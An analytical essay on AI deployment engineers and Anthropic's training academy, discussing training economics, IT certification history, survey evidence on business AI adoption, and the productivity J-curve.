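Most companies' own engineers know the business but have little practice with AI agents. They may build one or two in a year, while a consultant who moves between clients can see the same mistake several times and learn to avoid it. But consultants know less about each client's business. A Cognizant engineer may know how insurers generally handle claims, but not which manager controls the price agreements at a particular insurer. The client has to give consultants access and its experts' time, and then make sure that what they learn stays in the company. Nazarova warns AI companies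 that an outside deployment firm can take its methods with it when it leaves, and the same can happen to a company that hires consultants.

An in-house team also depends on the experts' willingness to explain their jobs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent* that Uber laid off 10 percent of its customer-service team in July, the first time it had linked job cuts to its use of AI. Constantin doesn't connect the cuts with the pods, but staff who know about the cuts may be reluctant to show an engineer every step of their work.

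Forrester recommends that companies use outside engineers now, while few have enough of their own, and later replace them with a permanent in-house team. Its model is Pivotal Labs, a firm that worked alongside clients' software teams until the clients could manage without it. Uber skipped the first stage and was forming a permanent team by July. A company without engineers like Uber's would need to put some of its own staff on the consultants' team from the first week. It would then need to pay them well enough to stay, because AI companies and consulting firms would also want to hire them after they finished two or three deployments.

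## Why would an AI company train other companies' engineers?

A company that trains a deployment engineer may lose them to a better-paying rival. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that this risk leads companies to train too few people. Anthropic is spending $100 million to train engineers it doesn't employ, but it earns money whenever an engineer builds something that uses Claude, whichever company they work for.

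### Who pays for skills that workers can take elsewhere?

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) distinguishes general training, which makes a worker more productive at many companies, from specific training, which helps mainly at the company that provides it. Suppose an engineer earns $188,000 a year and produces work worth that much. The employer pays $30,000 for a course in building AI agents, which raises the value of the engineer's work to $218,000 a year at any company. Rivals will pay up to $218,000, so the employer must match them or lose the engineer, and in either case it doesn't recover the $30,000.

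Becker concluded that a company in a competitive market would not pay any of the cost of general training. The engineer, who gains $30,000 a year, has good reason to pay instead, and can do so by accepting lower wages during the training. In Becker's formula, W = MP − C, the wage during training (W) equals the value of what the worker could otherwise produce (MP) minus the cost of the training (C). In this example, the engineer would earn $158,000 in the training year.

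If the course covered only the employer's own accounts system, rivals would still offer $188,000. The employer could keep the extra $30,000 a year, but only while the engineer stayed. Becker therefore expected employers to share the costs and gains of specific training with the worker. Paying the engineer $200,000, for instance, would make leaving less attractive.

The American military paid for general training and then offered skilled people less than they could earn as civilians, which Becker thought a profit-seeking company would avoid doing. Many left after their first term as a result. Well over 90 percent of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

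*Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) points out that many companies also pay for training in general skills. German apprentices follow a set curriculum and take an outside exam, so their skills are useful to any employer in the trade. Yet in 1991 the average apprentice cost the employer about 18,000 marks a year more than their work was worth, or about 6,000 marks excluding the cost of part-time trainers. American temporary-staffing agencies taught computer skills for free to people who could leave immediately afterwards.

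Acemoglu and Pischke explain this by dropping Becker's assumption that rivals bid wages up to the full value of a worker's skills. Changing jobs takes effort, and rivals can't easily judge a stranger's ability or how much they have learned. If rivals raise their offers by only $20,000 after the $30,000 course, the employer can match them, keep the remaining $10,000 a year and recover its money in three years. The employer gains only if training widens the gap between what the engineer produces and what they earn. An employer that already makes $10,000 a year from an untrained engineer, and would make the same from a trained one, has no reason to pay for the course.

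General skills can also be worth more when combined with knowledge of a particular company. In Acemoglu and Pischke's example, an employee makes better use of a piece of software if they know what their division is trying to achieve. Likewise, a deployment engineer who can build agents is more valuable to the building-materials wholesaler if they also know that one depot dates its delivery notes a day late. A rival that hired the engineer could use their skill with agents but not their knowledge of the depot.

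How often people change jobs also matters. In an earlier model by the same two economists, *Why Do Firms Train?*, either workers seldom leave and employers train them well, or workers leave often and employers train them little. The market for deployment engineers in 2026 looked more like the high-turnover outcome, since about a quarter of FDEs had been with their employer for less than six months. Employers there are likely to train too few people unless somebody else shares the cost.

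### Why Anthropic can ignore job changes

A course in Claude is largely general training for employers, because thousands of companies use Claude, but for Anthropic it is more like specific training. If an engineer moves from Capgemini to Morgan Stanley, Capgemini loses its investment, but Anthropic loses nothing as long as the engineer keeps building with Claude. Corfield told Millward that the skills gap was "a market problem" rather than one for partners or customers alone. Anthropic does lose if the engineer goes to a company that uses a competitor's model, because most of what the Academy teaches would be useful there too.

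Anthropic's return depends on how much additional Claude use each graduate generates. If half of what customers pay for Claude is left after computing costs, Anthropic needs $20,000 of additional use to recover the $10,000 it spends on each place. The wholesaler's agent handles 7,200 disputes a year. If each one uses 50 cents' worth of Claude, that comes to $3,600 a year, and Anthropic would need more than five years to recover its spending. At a company with ten times as many disputes, it would need less than seven months. That may be one reason Anthropic started with large customers and consulting firms.

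Skilled engineers also protect the product's reputation, because a customer whose project fails may blame the model. Software suppliers had the same worry in the 1990s. According to the Computing Research Association, companies such as Microsoft and Novell created certificates because they worried about the technical ability of the people using and maintaining their products.

### What the employer risks

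At the median advertised FDE salary of about $188,000, an employer pays a resident about $43,000 over the 12 weeks. For 10,000 residents, that is about $430 million, more than four times Anthropic's pledge. The training itself costs employers less than that, because residents spend much of their time on useful work, and Becker counted a trainee's time as a cost only because they could have used it to produce something else. If learning makes a resident a quarter less productive for 12 weeks, the training costs the employer about $11,000.

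The badge increases the risk of losing that investment. Without it, a rival would struggle to tell an engineer who had led a difficult deployment from one who had attended a few meetings about it, so it would offer less. An employer might therefore prefer the training without the badge.

*Certification of training and training outcomes* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 2000) gives a reason for employers to accept certificates. In its model, training works only if trainees make an effort that the employer can't observe. If outsiders can't tell who completed the training, trainees who work hard later earn the same wage as those who don't, so nobody makes the effort and the employer doesn't offer the training. A certificate from an outside body solves this by rewarding the people who did the work. The argument probably applies better to teenage apprentices than to senior engineers, whose managers will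 notice if a 12-week project goes badly.

There is also some evidence that training makes employees more likely to stay. *The Retention Effect of Training* (Dietz and Zwick, 2022) studied 4,318 employees at 149 German workplaces and found this effect by comparing people who took part in training with people who had planned to but missed it by chance. The effect was smaller if the skills were useful elsewhere or came with a certificate, and smaller still, but still positive, if an outside institution provided and certified the training. The Academy's training has all of these features. But few of the German employees probably had recruiters offering them $400,000, so employers of badge holders will probably lose more people.

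Consulting firms can profit directly from the badge by showing it to clients and charging more for the engineer's time. The temporary-staffing agencies profited in much the same way, by taking a share of what their trainees earned. A bank whose engineers work only on its own systems can't profit from the badge this way.

### Training, hiring and lending compared

A company that needs a deployment engineer can train one of its own staff, hire one or borrow one from a supplier. The table uses the Academy as its example of training and takes its figures for borrowing from AWS's plan for customer engagements and Microsoft's budget for its Frontier Company.

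| | Training | Hiring | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 13 weeks from the first class | Days to months, plus time to learn the company's systems | About 45 days for an AWS engagement |
| Spending per engineer | $10,000 from Anthropic, plus about $43,000 in salary from the employer | About $188,000 a year in salary, plus recruitment costs | About $417,000 per staff member at Microsoft, over an unstated period |
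| Employer | Customer or consulting firm | The company that needs the work | Supplier |
| Where the knowledge stays | With the customer or consulting firm, while the engineer stays | With the company, while the engineer stays | Partly with the supplier, partly in runbooks and with the customer's staff |
| Dependence on the supplier | Moderate, because the engineer knows Claude best | Low, if the engineer knows several suppliers' models | High, because the supplier's staff built the system |

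Microsoft's $2.5 billion divided by 6,000 people is about $417,000 per person, roughly 42 times the $10,000 Anthropic spends per place. The two figures measure different things, because Microsoft's budget probably includes salaries and its 6,000 people include salespeople, while Anthropic's figure excludes the engineer's pay.

If Microsoft's money lasts two years, it comes to about $208,000 per person per year. An Academy engineer with a $188,000 salary would cost Anthropic and the employer a combined $198,000 in the first year. Almost all of the 42-fold difference therefore comes from who pays the salary and for how long.

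Anthropic could instead have used its $100 million to employ about 530 engineers for a year at $188,000 each. Training 10,000 people produces more deployment work than hiring those engineers if it raises each person's productivity by more than 5.3 percent for one year. That is a small gain to expect from a 12-week programme. The required gain would be somewhat larger if Anthropic charged customers for the 530 engineers' work and used the income to hire more.

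### What happened to earlier certificates?

Technology suppliers have certified other companies' staff since 1989, when Novell, a maker of office network software, introduced its first certificate. *A Parallel Postsecondary Universe* (Adelman, 2000), a study for the US Department of Education, estimated that about 1.6 million people held 2.4 million certificates by early 2000. The number of Microsoft Certified Systems Engineers grew from 35,000 in autumn 1997 to 280,000 in June 2000. Limited data suggested that employers paid for more than half of candidates. Amazon Web Services started a similar scheme for cloud engineers in 2013.

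These schemes produced more people who could pass exams, but not all of them could do the work. Redmond Magazine's *The State of Microsoft Certification* (2002) describes "paper" certificate holders with no real experience, and repeats a story about a new employee with five certifications who couldn't connect a computer to a shared drive. ITWeb reported that school-leavers in South Africa rushed to become MCSEs, many using websites that published exam questions. Salaries for experienced people fell, and the newcomers' poor work damaged the certificate's reputation. Cisco Press also blames leaked questions for the certificates' loss of value after the 1990s.

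Adelman read more than 3,500 job adverts from 1998 and 1999 and found that about one in eight mentioned a certificate, usually as an advantage rather than a requirement. Certified network staff could earn significantly more than others, according to *Who Values Technology Certification?*, an article based on a survey of large American companies. The higher pay may partly reflect who was doing the hiring. In 92 pairs of colleagues, personnel staff valued network certificates more than technical staff did. All 11 personnel staff in a follow-up discussion said that a certificate spared them from judging technical skill themselves. Only four of the 27 technical staff in a separate discussion thought certificates reflected ability. The groups were small and the participants volunteered, but the technical staff were better placed to judge technical skill.

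The pay advantage of certification weakened later. eWeek's *Study Shows Downside of IT Certification* reports that extra pay for skills without a certificate rose 4.4 percent in the year to early 2006, compared with 2.6 percent for certified skills. Three Novell certificates were among those losing value. Electronic Design's *Weighing The Pros And Cons Of Vendor-Specific Certifications* explains that Novell's certificates had suffered because its products declined. Even a capable engineer could therefore end up with a credential that few employers wanted.

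Certificates also did not keep engineers loyal to one supplier. In a 1997 survey that Adelman cites, 31 percent of candidates were seeking their first certificate, down from 56 percent three years earlier, and some candidates already had one from another supplier. Novell had awarded about 545,000 certificates of its two main types by late 1999, but many of its customers moved to Microsoft's network software.

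The Academy avoids some of these problems, because nobody can pass a 12-week project by memorising leaked answers, and the residents are already senior engineers. Anthropic's cheaper exams are more like the old certificates. *Claude Certified Architect* describes one that costs $99. The closest precedent for the residency badge is Cisco's expert certificate, the CCIE, which requires a practical lab exam. Only 4,996 people held it in July 2000, about half as many as Anthropic wants to train by the end of 2027.

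The badge will also go out of date. Novell required its certified engineers to pass a new exam by 31 August 2000 or lose their certificates, and Claude changes much faster than office networks did. Corfield told Millward that the residency was not "one and done" because the technology keeps changing, so badge holders may need to return for more training.

### Does the training tie customers to Claude?

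The most common suspicion about supplier training is that it creates lock-in by making it too costly for customers to leave. Tunguz (2026), writing as an investor in *The $10B FDE Boom*, argues that once a team has learned one AI company's methods, few managers will volunteer to retrain it on a competitor's: "The switching cost is institutional, not technical." The argument is about engineers whom suppliers lend to customers, but it applies to the Academy too. Forrester adds that leaving becomes more expensive as a company's data and working methods build up around one supplier's platform.

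At the wholesaler, the engineer would have written the agent's instructions for Claude, and the clerks would have learned which mistakes to look for. Switching to another model would mean redoing some of that work. But choosing a task, getting access to the data and satisfying the security staff are much the same with any model. The wholesaler could also run its 500 old disputes through a competitor's model and compare the results.

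A badge holder has a small personal reason not to look for another model, because the badge is worth more while the company uses Claude. An engineer employed by an AI company has a much stronger reason. Lock-in is therefore a more serious objection to lending engineers than to training them, and Novell's experience suggests that trained staff don't stop customers from leaving for a product they prefer. In TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, Mahesh Kumar, the marketing chief of a software company, suggests judging lent engineers partly by whether the customer can manage without them. A good test for the Academy would be whether its graduates can replace Claude with another model without Anthropic's help. Employers can make this easier by keeping their own connectors and test cases, and by training some engineers on a competitor's model.

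### Who grades the engineers, and who gets the places?

Anthropic designs the course, supports the projects and decides who passes. It also has a financial interest in awarding many badges and in projects that use Claude heavily. A resident might discover in the third week that a simple database search would do the job better than an agent. The resident should tell the employer, but doing so might leave them with no Claude project for the final assessment.

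German apprentices take exams set by chambers of commerce and crafts rather than by their employers. In the 1990s, outside companies ran the exams for technology certificates, but the suppliers still decided what to test. Anthropic has good reason to keep its standards high, since a badge that customers don't trust would be useless to it. Microsoft had the same reason and still ended up with "paper" engineers, who had passed the exams but lacked practical skill. Independent examiners could mark a sample of the Academy's projects and check how many of the systems were still in use a year later.

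Another objection is that the places will go to the companies that need help least. The eight employers Anthropic named at the launch are all large. A small company might struggle to take part even if the training were free. If the wholesaler has three programmers, sending one on the residency leaves two to do its usual work for 12 weeks.

The small consultancies that Anthropic admits could serve smaller clients. Claude Corps will also send fellows to more than 400 nonprofits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, but the fellows are at the start of their careers and are a poor substitute for senior engineers. Some Academy graduates will eventually move to smaller companies, as military pilots moved to airlines, but the highest-paying companies will probably hire them first.

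Some residents would also have learned the skills without the Academy, since senior engineers are often good at teaching themselves. In a 1997 survey by Microsoft, 98 percent of its certificate holders said they had used self-study. If half of the Academy's graduates would have become equally good without it, Anthropic is paying $20,000 for each engineer it adds to the supply. If nine in ten would have, it is paying $100,000, and 10,000 badges would add only 1,000 engineers.

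Anthropic could measure this if it received more suitable nominations than it had places. It could choose among equally qualified nominees by lottery and, a year later, compare the deployments of those it admitted with those of the nominees it turned away. Anthropic could plan this comparison from the start, whereas Dietz and Zwick relied on people who had missed training by chance.

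## Is a lack of skilled people what holds back AI in companies?

By October 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used AI, but far fewer could show that it had made them more productive. The recruiters Christian & Timbers say companies have "a talent problem", and Anthropic is training engineers partly in the hope of increasing adoption. Surveys partly support this view, because companies that consider AI and decide against it usually cite a lack of expertise. But companies also have to change how they work before they benefit from AI, and extra engineers can do only part of that work.

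### How many companies use AI?

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine.

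The Bureau has changed the question twice, which makes comparisons over longer periods unreliable. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 12 percent of the largest companies said yes in September 2025. By February 2026, after the Bureau had broadened the question, about 30 percent did. On 19 October 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses unsure whether they used it rose to 13.9 percent, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

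Other governments also report fast growth from a low base. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1 percent in 2023. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports a rise in Britain from 12 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026. But many companies have no interest in AI. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that 52.7 percent of businesses in Canada had no plans to use it.

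Surveys of managers give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of the companies used AI. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that used AI regularly. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several such figures, including one from the payments company Ramp, and explains that each measures something different.

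| Source | Who was counted | What counted as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | American businesses with employees | Use in the previous two weeks | 24.6% |
| Eurostat | EU businesses with 10 or more employees | Use of AI in 2025 | 20% |
| Office for National Statistics, from The Next Web | British businesses with 10 or more employees | Use of at least one AI technology | 35% |
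| Ramp, from Benaich | American businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Companies in four countries | Use reported by an executive | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

The same company can count as a user in one survey and not in another. If the building-materials wholesaler's sales manager occasionally writes an email with a free chatbot, an executive might say that the company uses AI. The Census Bureau would count it only if the manager had done so in the past two weeks, and Ramp would never count it because the company paid nothing.

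Company size also matters. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, while most businesses in the Census survey are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Many companies that use AI make little use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found in the same Census data that 57 percent of firms using AI had it in only one to three business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, and production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. The Office for National Statistics found that the average British user used about 1.4 AI technologies in 2023 and only 1.6 in 2026. The executives whom Yotzov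 and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Why use doesn't always raise profits

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives whether AI had affected their company's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not. Some of the executives' companies didn't use AI. If every company without AI reported no effect, about 84 percent of the companies with AI did too.

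McKinsey's respondents were more positive, but the share who credited AI with at least some effect on operating profit was about 37 percent in both 2025 and 2026. Only about 6 percent were "high performers", which McKinsey defines as respondents who credit AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and call its effect significant. Meanwhile, the share whose companies were extending AI across the business rose from 38 to 44 percent.

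Yet 80 percent of the same respondents said that AI had made them more productive. Both results can be true. Suppose AI saves each of the wholesaler's clerks half an hour a day. If they spend it answering emails more carefully, customers may be happier, but the company has the same wage bill and the same sales. It profits only if the clerks handle more disputes or if it moves one of them to other work, and a manager has to make that decision rather than an engineer.

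The time saved may also be less than people think, because they are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. Productivity data are not yet conclusive. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) compared British companies that used AI with those that didn't, and the spread of productivity looked almost identical in the two groups.

### Three explanations

Companies may have too few people who can put AI into production. If so, a company that hires deployment engineers should soon do better than a similar company that can't find any. Small companies should struggle most, since they can't match the pay. About 55 percent of large companies in the EU use AI, against 17 percent of small ones, and The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* attributes the gap to whether a company has its own data engineer.

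The problem may instead lie in how companies are organised, with scattered records, unwritten rules and nobody with the authority to change a process that crosses three departments. In that case good engineers will achieve little until managers act, and companies that redesign their work will pull ahead of those that add AI to the old process. Forrester makes this case, saying that agents "cannot read any of" the decades of business logic that most companies have in spreadsheets, exceptions and the memories of long-serving staff.

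Forrester also argues that suppliers have reached the same conclusion, because none of the roughly $9 billion they committed to deployment businesses went into a better model. This is weaker evidence, because the suppliers were also spending heavily on models, and spending money to hire engineers could equally mean that customers lack them.

The third possibility is that AI products are still too unreliable, or too hard to connect to other software. If so, even well-run companies with skilled staff would often fail with AI, and results should improve with each new model even if customers change little.

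These explanations overlap. The wholesaler's accounts system has no modern connection, so the agent can't use it. That is a problem with the product, but a good engineer can solve it in a few weeks, so the company might equally call it a lack of skills. It might also blame itself for putting off replacing the system since the 1990s.

### What companies say is stopping them

Eurostat's survey gives the strongest support to the skills explanation. In 2025, 70.3 percent of businesses that had considered AI but not adopted it cited a lack of relevant expertise as a reason. Uncertainty about the legal consequences came second and data protection third. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports that 70.89 percent cited a lack of expertise in 2024, and notes that the survey leaves out finance, farming, mining and all businesses with fewer than ten people.

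The share of companies citing a lack of expertise is much smaller when measured against all companies. Euronews (2026) reports that 10.51 percent of EU companies with 50 to 249 employees cited a lack of technical expertise, 6.38 percent cited incompatibility with existing equipment, software or systems, and 5.67 percent cited cost. If about 70 percent of the medium-sized companies that considered AI and decided against it also cited a lack of expertise, that group makes up only about 15 percent of medium-sized companies. Most of the others either already used AI or had never seriously considered it.

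A comparison between countries also complicates the skills explanation. Among medium-sized companies, complaints about a lack of expertise are most common in Denmark, at 15.44 percent, and Denmark has the highest AI adoption rate in the EU. Finland is near the top on both measures too. If a lack of expertise kept adoption down, these complaints should be most common where adoption is lowest. The likely reason they aren't is that more Danish and Finnish companies have tried to use AI and discovered which skills they lack by trying.

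In the British government's survey, the most common obstacle was instead the lack of an identified need for AI. In the first wave, in early 2025, 71 percent cited this and 60 percent cited limited skills, according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026). Ethical concerns were less common, but 80 percent of the businesses that had them called them significant. Eurostat asked only businesses that had considered AI, so it would have missed many that saw no need for it. An engineer could help some of these businesses find a use for AI, but others, such as a plasterer with two employees and few invoices to dispute, may be right that they don't need it.

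*AI Adoption Research* reports that, in the same British survey, just over half of the businesses already using AI felt ready to use more of it, but only a third of those planning to start felt ready to do so. The government repeated the survey between January and April 2026, with 3,503 telephone interviews (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). The share of businesses using AI had doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 percent (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). The number of skilled people in Britain is unlikely to have doubled in the same year, so many businesses must have started without waiting for them, probably with simple tools.

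Researchers in the euro area asked companies that used AI sparingly or not at all what held them back. A lack of relevant skills again came first, followed by privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Companies that use AI more may face other obstacles. *UK firms are spending more on AI than ever before* (Hale, 2026) reports that British companies blame data for holding them back. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI.

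"Skills" can also mean several things. A company that cites a lack of skills may need a deployment engineer, a lawyer who understands AI regulation, or clerks who can tell when an AI agent is wrong. Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026) describes a British study which estimated that better AI skills across the whole workforce would raise productivity by about 2.3 percent by 2035. Ten thousand engineers would contribute little to that gain unless they also taught their colleagues.

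Managers may not know what is really holding them back. It is also easier to tell an interviewer that the company can't find engineers than that two of its directors won't share a database. Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis similarly found that the reasons companies gave for adopting AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to TechInformed.

### Do companies with skilled staff do better?

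A better test would compare companies that have skilled people with similar companies that don't. The closest large study predates today's AI agents. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues used employees' CVs to measure how many AI specialists American companies employed during the 2010s. Companies with larger increases in their share of AI specialists also had faster growth in sales and employment, mainly by bringing out new products, but their output per worker did not rise faster than other companies'.

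This supports the idea that a lack of skilled people limits companies' growth, but counts against the idea that it limits their productivity. However, the specialists mostly built prediction software, and growth may have led to the hiring, since successful companies can afford more specialists. The growth was concentrated in companies that were already large, which suggests that specialists were more valuable at companies with plenty of data.

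McKinsey's findings on high performers give some support to the organisational explanation. These companies were more likely than others to redesign whole workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones, and their leaders were more committed to the work. Uber's own engineers also found their biggest gains in redesigning workflows. But McKinsey picked out the high performers by their results and then looked for what they had in common. Managers whose projects succeed may remember more commitment than there was, and companies with good engineers may find it easier to redesign their work. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells advice on reorganising companies.

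The explanation that AI products aren't good enough is weakest for profits. AI models improved greatly between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, yet the share of respondents who saw any effect on profit stayed at about 37 percent. Product quality may still have held back particular uses. The share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent over the same year, as one would expect if agents had become reliable enough to use. The share of smaller organisations doing so stayed at 22 percent although they could buy the same models, so they must have lacked something else, whether engineers, money or enough repetitive work to justify an agent.

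### The 95 percent and the 32 percent

The most quoted figure about failed AI projects comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They concluded that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which produces text, images or software. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

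The report found that 60 percent of organisations had evaluated an AI tool made for a particular task, 20 percent had reached a pilot and 5 percent had reached production. One in four organisations that ran a pilot therefore reached production. The often-repeated claim that "95 percent of pilots fail" overstates the failure rate because it counts organisations that never ran a pilot. By comparison, about 40 percent of organisations had put general-purpose chatbots into use.

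Critics also objected to the small sample and to the definition of success, which required users or executives to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three, so one more success would have noticeably changed the result. A project that saved money only after a year would have counted as a failure. Project NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends agents that learn and work together.

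The report is odd evidence for a shortage of engineers, because Challapally and colleagues said that talent was not the core barrier. They blamed the products, most of which did not retain feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. However, projects with an outside partner reached deployment about twice as often as those that companies built alone. This fits the skills explanation if the partners had better engineers, but companies may instead have bought products for the easy tasks and built their own for the hard ones.

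Accenture's survey was more encouraging, with 32 percent of leaders reporting lasting, company-wide impact from AI. That is surprisingly close to the 37 percent in McKinsey's survey who saw any effect on profit, and far above the 6 percent McKinsey classed as high performers. The two firms asked different people, and the leaders Accenture surveyed could presumably count faster work or happier customers as impact even if profits hadn't changed. Accenture also earns money by helping companies that haven't seen such impact.

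Yotzov and colleagues provide a better guide than either figure because they surveyed far more companies and worked with central banks to reach a broad sample. Their results suggest the MIT group was right that gains were rare, though the group's evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 95 percent. Christian & Timbers reported in July 2026 that fewer than one in five of the companies it studied got a meaningful return from AI agents, and blamed a lack of elite engineers. This argument is partly circular because the firm's definition of "elite" requires measurable results.

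### The productivity J-curve

Low returns in the first few years don't necessarily mean that a technology has failed. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that technologies with many uses, such as computers and AI, require large investments that official statistics mostly miss. A company has to redesign its processes, train its staff and organize its data. Accountants record the wages of the people who do this work but seldom count what they create as an asset, so the company looks less productive than it is.

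Suppose the wholesaler has 100 employees who together produce $10 million a year, or $100,000 each. In the first year of its AI project, five of them stop their usual work to write down the clerks' rules, clean up the price agreements and train their colleagues. Measured output falls to $9.5 million, or $95,000 per employee. But the five have built something worth perhaps $500,000, so the company's true output hasn't changed. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual work, and the better process raises output to $10.8 million, or $108,000 each. Measured productivity has risen nearly 14 percent from its low point, but the true improvement is 8 percent. On a graph, the dip and rise look like a letter J.

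The same reasoning gives a simple formula for the error in measured productivity growth:

measured growth ≈ true growth + (a × growth in hidden assets) − (b × growth in hidden investment)

Here "hidden assets" are things such as redesigned processes and trained staff, and "hidden investment" is the yearly effort to create them. The weight *a* is the share of income that the assets earn, and *b* is the value of the investment as a share of output. At first the investment grows quickly while the assets earn little, so the last term dominates and measured growth is too low. Later the investment levels off and the assets earn more, so measured growth is too high. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after adjusting for hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures.

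*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, provides some direct evidence on AI. It used Census data on American manufacturers and found that productivity fell after they adopted AI, with gains coming later. The losses were larger at older companies, which fits the idea that established ways of working are hard to change. The data end in 2021, before companies could use models like Claude, and factories may differ from offices.

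The J-curve doesn't excuse every disappointing project. A company at the bottom of the J looks the same as one that has wasted its money, and a manager can't tell from the theory how long the dip should last. To tell them apart, the manager could check whether the project has produced anything lasting, such as usable records or a simpler process. If five people have spent a year in meetings and the sales manager's folder is still closed, the company has spent money without making the investment that could bring later gains.

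Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues do expect AI to increase productivity at their companies, by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Their predictions deserve some caution, because companies have become good at forecasting whether they will use AI but are worse at forecasting its effects. Just over 20 percent of American businesses expected in late 2025 to be using it within six months, and just over 21 percent were. But about twice as many of McKinsey's respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce as later reported that it had.

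### Can the shortage be a symptom?

Deployment engineers do much of the work that the J-curve describes, such as sorting out records and unwritten rules. A company that has neglected these things for 20 years needs more of an engineer's time than one that has kept them in order, so disorganised companies increase demand for engineers.

Delays can account for a large share of that demand. Suppose 1,000 companies each want one agent, and a team of five engineers can build one in 45 days if the data are ready. Each team can build about eight a year, so 125 teams, or 625 engineers, can serve all the companies in that time. If waiting for data and approvals doubles the length of each project, the same work takes 1,250 engineers. Recruiters would see the extra 625 as a shortage, but the companies could end it without training anyone by providing the data and approvals on the first day.

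The shortage also causes delays, because companies don't always know what they need to fix. Without an engineer's advice, the wholesaler might spend a year cleaning up its entire customer database when the agent needs only the price agreements and delivery notes. An engineer can also build a rough version in a week and show managers what is missing. That may persuade the sales manager to cooperate when a memo did not. If no engineer is available for a year, the changes may start a year late.

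An engineer usually can't order managers to share data, remove an approval step or move staff to other work. More engineers will therefore help most at companies whose managers are ready to make these changes. At other companies, an additional engineer may just end up waiting for access to data. The Academy partly selects for companies that are ready by requiring each nominee to bring a project that their employer supports.

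Anthropic could find out which problem is more common by asking its residents to record how much of their 12 weeks they spend building and how much they spend waiting for data, decisions and approvals. More engineers should mean more working systems if residents spend most of their time building. But if they spend half of it waiting, employers could gain nearly as much by removing the delays for their existing engineers as by hiring more.

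## Will better AI remove the need for deployment engineers?

AI agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and much of a deployment is software work. The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers* reports that Google thinks AI can automate some of what FDEs do, while its rivals spend billions of dollars hiring them. But Google was also hurrying to hire FDEs in May 2026, so it evidently still expects to need them. How many FDEs Google and others will need depends on which parts of the job AI can take over and how many more projects companies start once each one costs less.

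### The case that the need is temporary

Mahesh Kumar argues in TechRadar that heavy demand for FDEs is a sign of immature products. As an industry matures, suppliers build repeated work into their software instead of redoing it for each customer, as Palantir did with Foundry. Salesforce says its early FDE customers wanted better ways to measure their agents' performance, so it built Agentforce Observability, a set of monitoring tools that customers can now buy instead of having an engineer build them.

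Google Cloud sells other parts of a deployment as standard features. IT Brief Australia describes a service that keeps an agent running for up to seven days, a memory that stores earlier decisions, and a permission system that gives each agent only the access it needs. With these features, the engineer at the building-materials wholesaler would write less code to handle a dispute that waits three days for a delivery note. Google also wants staff with no technical training to build their own agents, according to TechRadar.

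Standard connections save work too. When a software company publishes an MCP connector for its product, engineers at thousands of customers don't have to write their own. But nobody is likely to publish a connector for the wholesaler's old accounts system.

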